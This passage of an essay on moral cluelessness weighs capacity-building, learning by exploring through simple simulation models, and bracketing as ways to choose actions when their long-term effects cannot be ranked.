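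Bostrom thinks building capacity is a reasonable guess, though he concedes that a further crucial consideration could show it was a mistake. DiGiovanni is more doubtful, because nobody can build capacity in general. People have to do something specific, such as building a movement, gaining influence over AI companies or helping one country get ahead of another, and each of these has side effects. If the United States won a race to build AI, for example, liberal democratic values might become more powerful, but the race might also make AI more likely to end up with harmful goals.

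DiGiovanni sees risks even in saving money and doing private research, which look safer. Others might copy the saver and fail to fund something valuable that couldn't wait. A researcher might talk herself into a worse project than she would otherwise have chosen. These examples seem rather strained to me. We could invent equally plausible stories in which the savings or the research do unexpected good, though DiGiovanni would again say that we can't weigh the good stories against the bad ones.

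Any particular proposal for building capacity therefore looks like one more rung on the ladder. The claim that a wiser civilisation would do better is much safer but much less useful for choosing a project, which is the trade-off Bostrom described for signposts. Private research probably comes closest to escaping this problem, since a person who keeps her conclusions to herself can abandon them later.

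### Learning by acting

If we can't find a project that we're confident would do more good than harm, we might still learn something by trying one. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, uses three simple models to argue that exploring beats abstaining over a long enough period. The user who posted it discloses that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote all of it, including the simulation code. He chose the argument from several that Claude had proposed, reproduced the results and endorses the conclusion.

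In one model, simulated reasoners choose 500 times between ten projects of unknown value and a safe option worth nothing. About half the projects are harmful, and a reasoner who tries one gets a noisy measurement of its value. The essay compares three reasoners over 300 runs:

| Reasoner | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Uses exact probabilities and favours projects that seem promising | 661 |
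| Free-picking | Uses a range of estimates and picks at random among options that no other clearly beats | 670 |
| Defaulting | Uses the same range but acts only if a project looks good under every estimate | 0 |

The small difference between the first two could be due to chance. The free-picking reasoner begins with eleven options it can't rank, has fewer than two left on average after 100 choices, and ends with one. The defaulting reasoner never acts, because its estimates all start with ranges that include zero, and without acting it gets no evidence that could narrow them.

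That last result follows from the set-up, so it didn't need a simulation. It is still a good objection to anyone who treats "no verdict" as a reason to do nothing. But DiGiovanni replied under dan.pandori's post that he had never recommended inaction, since doing nothing is one of the options he thinks we can't rank. The post had argued that, on this reading, his view makes almost no practical difference, since people could go on picking ambitious projects as before. DiGiovanni answered that they could choose for other kinds of reasons. In reply, dan.pandori accepted that the argument doesn't favour inaction.

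The free-picking reasoner also has an advantage over altruists because it measures exactly what it cares about. The essay's next model removes all feedback. A reasoner chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values, using a guess unrelated to the truth. Over 200,000 trials, choices based on the guess had an average value of 0.001, the same as a coin toss and indistinguishable from zero. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. Lewis could reply that the model assumes our guesses about the far future are completely uninformative, which he disputes.

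### How long is the long run?

The third model is the essay's main argument. A familiar activity yields 1 unit per step. A single try is enough to find out whether an unfamiliar activity is good or bad. If it is good, it yields 2 units per step. If it is bad, it does 50 units of harm on that first try, and the reasoner then goes back to the familiar activity.

Let *p* be the probability that the unfamiliar activity turns out well and *T* the number of steps available. Exploring gains *T* units in the good case. In the bad case it loses 51, the harm plus the unit the reasoner would have earned on that step. Exploring is therefore better when *p* is above

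51/(51 + *T*)

This threshold is 84% with 10 steps, 34% with 100 and 9% with 500. Suppose a reasoner can say only that *p* lies between 15% and 90%. With 500 steps, exploring is better for every value in that range, so she should explore even under DiGiovanni's demanding standard.

DiGiovanni granted, for the sake of argument, that exploring is better for some number of steps, *T*, but pointed out that we don't know what *T* is. At a probability of 15%, exploring is better only if there are at least 290 steps. If the reasoner knows only that there will be between 100 and 1,000 steps, exploring could be worth anything from −28 to +895 units, and she again has no verdict.

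He also objected that the model conflates discovering some new considerations, which usually happens when we try something, with discovering all the considerations that could change an action's sign. The second is much harder, and we need it to know whether the action is good. A funder who supports a small nanotechnology project may learn about its uses and still never think of the weapon that matters most. In the model, one try reveals everything. If real learning is much slower, *T* may have to be very large before exploring is worthwhile.

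I most doubt the assumption that the reasoner can always go back. Suppose the bad outcome loses her all *T* steps. Exploring then gains *T* with probability *p* and loses *T* otherwise, so it is better only if *p* is above 50%, however large *T* is. A longer future makes exploring more attractive when the loss from a mistake is limited, but not when a mistake could end that future. This supports Bostrom's warning about irrevocable acts more than it supports exploring in general.

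In his reply, dan.pandori described the remaining disagreement as empirical. He thinks that learning to predict the near future will make us better at predicting the far future. He asked DiGiovanni what he could see tomorrow that would convince him we can know the long-term effects of our actions. The question is fair because a position that no forecasting success could weaken would be hard to test.

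### Bracketing

Another response is to leave out the effects we have no clue about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea as a different account of how we ought to choose, not as a shortcut to higher expected value.

Their example is a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a child, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which could grant a sick child's wish. Saving the child is worth 10 units and granting the wish is worth 1. Future generations get 50 units, or −100 if resources run out. The chance that resources run out is 30% with the Make-A-Wish donation, but anywhere from 30% to 80% with the malaria donation, because it may affect population growth.

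The wish is then worth 6 units in total, and the malaria donation between −60 and +15, so we can't rank them. If we set aside future generations, for whom we can't say which donation is better, the malaria donation wins by 10 to 1.

Kollin and colleagues consider two ways of deciding what to set aside. In the bottom-up version, we drop each individual for whom the comparison is unclear and add up the rest. This can go badly wrong. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and either Bob or Cat 10, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cat would have got nothing under A. We can't say which option is better for Bob or for Cat, so we count only Ann and choose A, even though B produces 20 units in total and A only 11, whether or not the event happens.

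The top-down version, which they prefer, looks for the largest groups for which the total comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so it chooses B. If several such groups favour different options, it gives no verdict. That could easily happen in practice, since a campaign against eating meat might clearly help farmed animals but harm wild ones, and we could build one group around each.

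Some still defend the bottom-up version, including Impartial Partially (2026) in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. One difficulty is that an action can change who will exist. If some happy people will exist only if we choose A and others only if we choose B, the comparison is clear for each of them, so the method counts them all. We may then be as clueless about the total as we were before.

The main objection to both versions is that they can rank options in a circle. Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit for people alive now, B is better than C by 1 unit for them, and we have no clue how either pair compares for future people. Bracketing ranks A above B and B above C. But if we know that C is better than A by at least 8 units for future people, that outweighs A's 2-unit advantage for people alive now, and bracketing ranks C above A. Someone who followed these rankings one at a time could pay a small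 fee for each swap and end up with her original option and less money.

Kollin and colleagues reply that she should compare whole plans instead of single swaps. She first rules out plans that are clearly worse when she counts everybody, such as paying to end up where she started, and then uses bracketing to choose among the rest. That prevents the loss, but it means she must decide at the beginning what to set aside. Clifton acknowledges that they don't yet have a satisfactory account of how to bracket when new information might change which effects are clear.

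Ladders are difficult because new information can keep reversing the verdict. If the donor learned that the malaria donation had a 70% to 80% chance of exhausting resources, its total value would be between −60 and −45. She would no longer set future generations aside, and her verdict would flip to the wish. Bracketing lets her ignore a rung while its effect is unclear, but the next rung with a clear effect could still reverse her verdict.

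It may also not separate the near future from the far future as neatly as the donation example suggests. Someone with no clue about the effects of AI might expect bracketing to favour faster hardware because it would benefit medicine, but AI could kill the same patients whom better medicine would save. It is therefore unclear whether faster hardware would be better even for those patients. Under the bottom-up version, the case for faster hardware might then depend entirely on people who will die before such AI could arrive.
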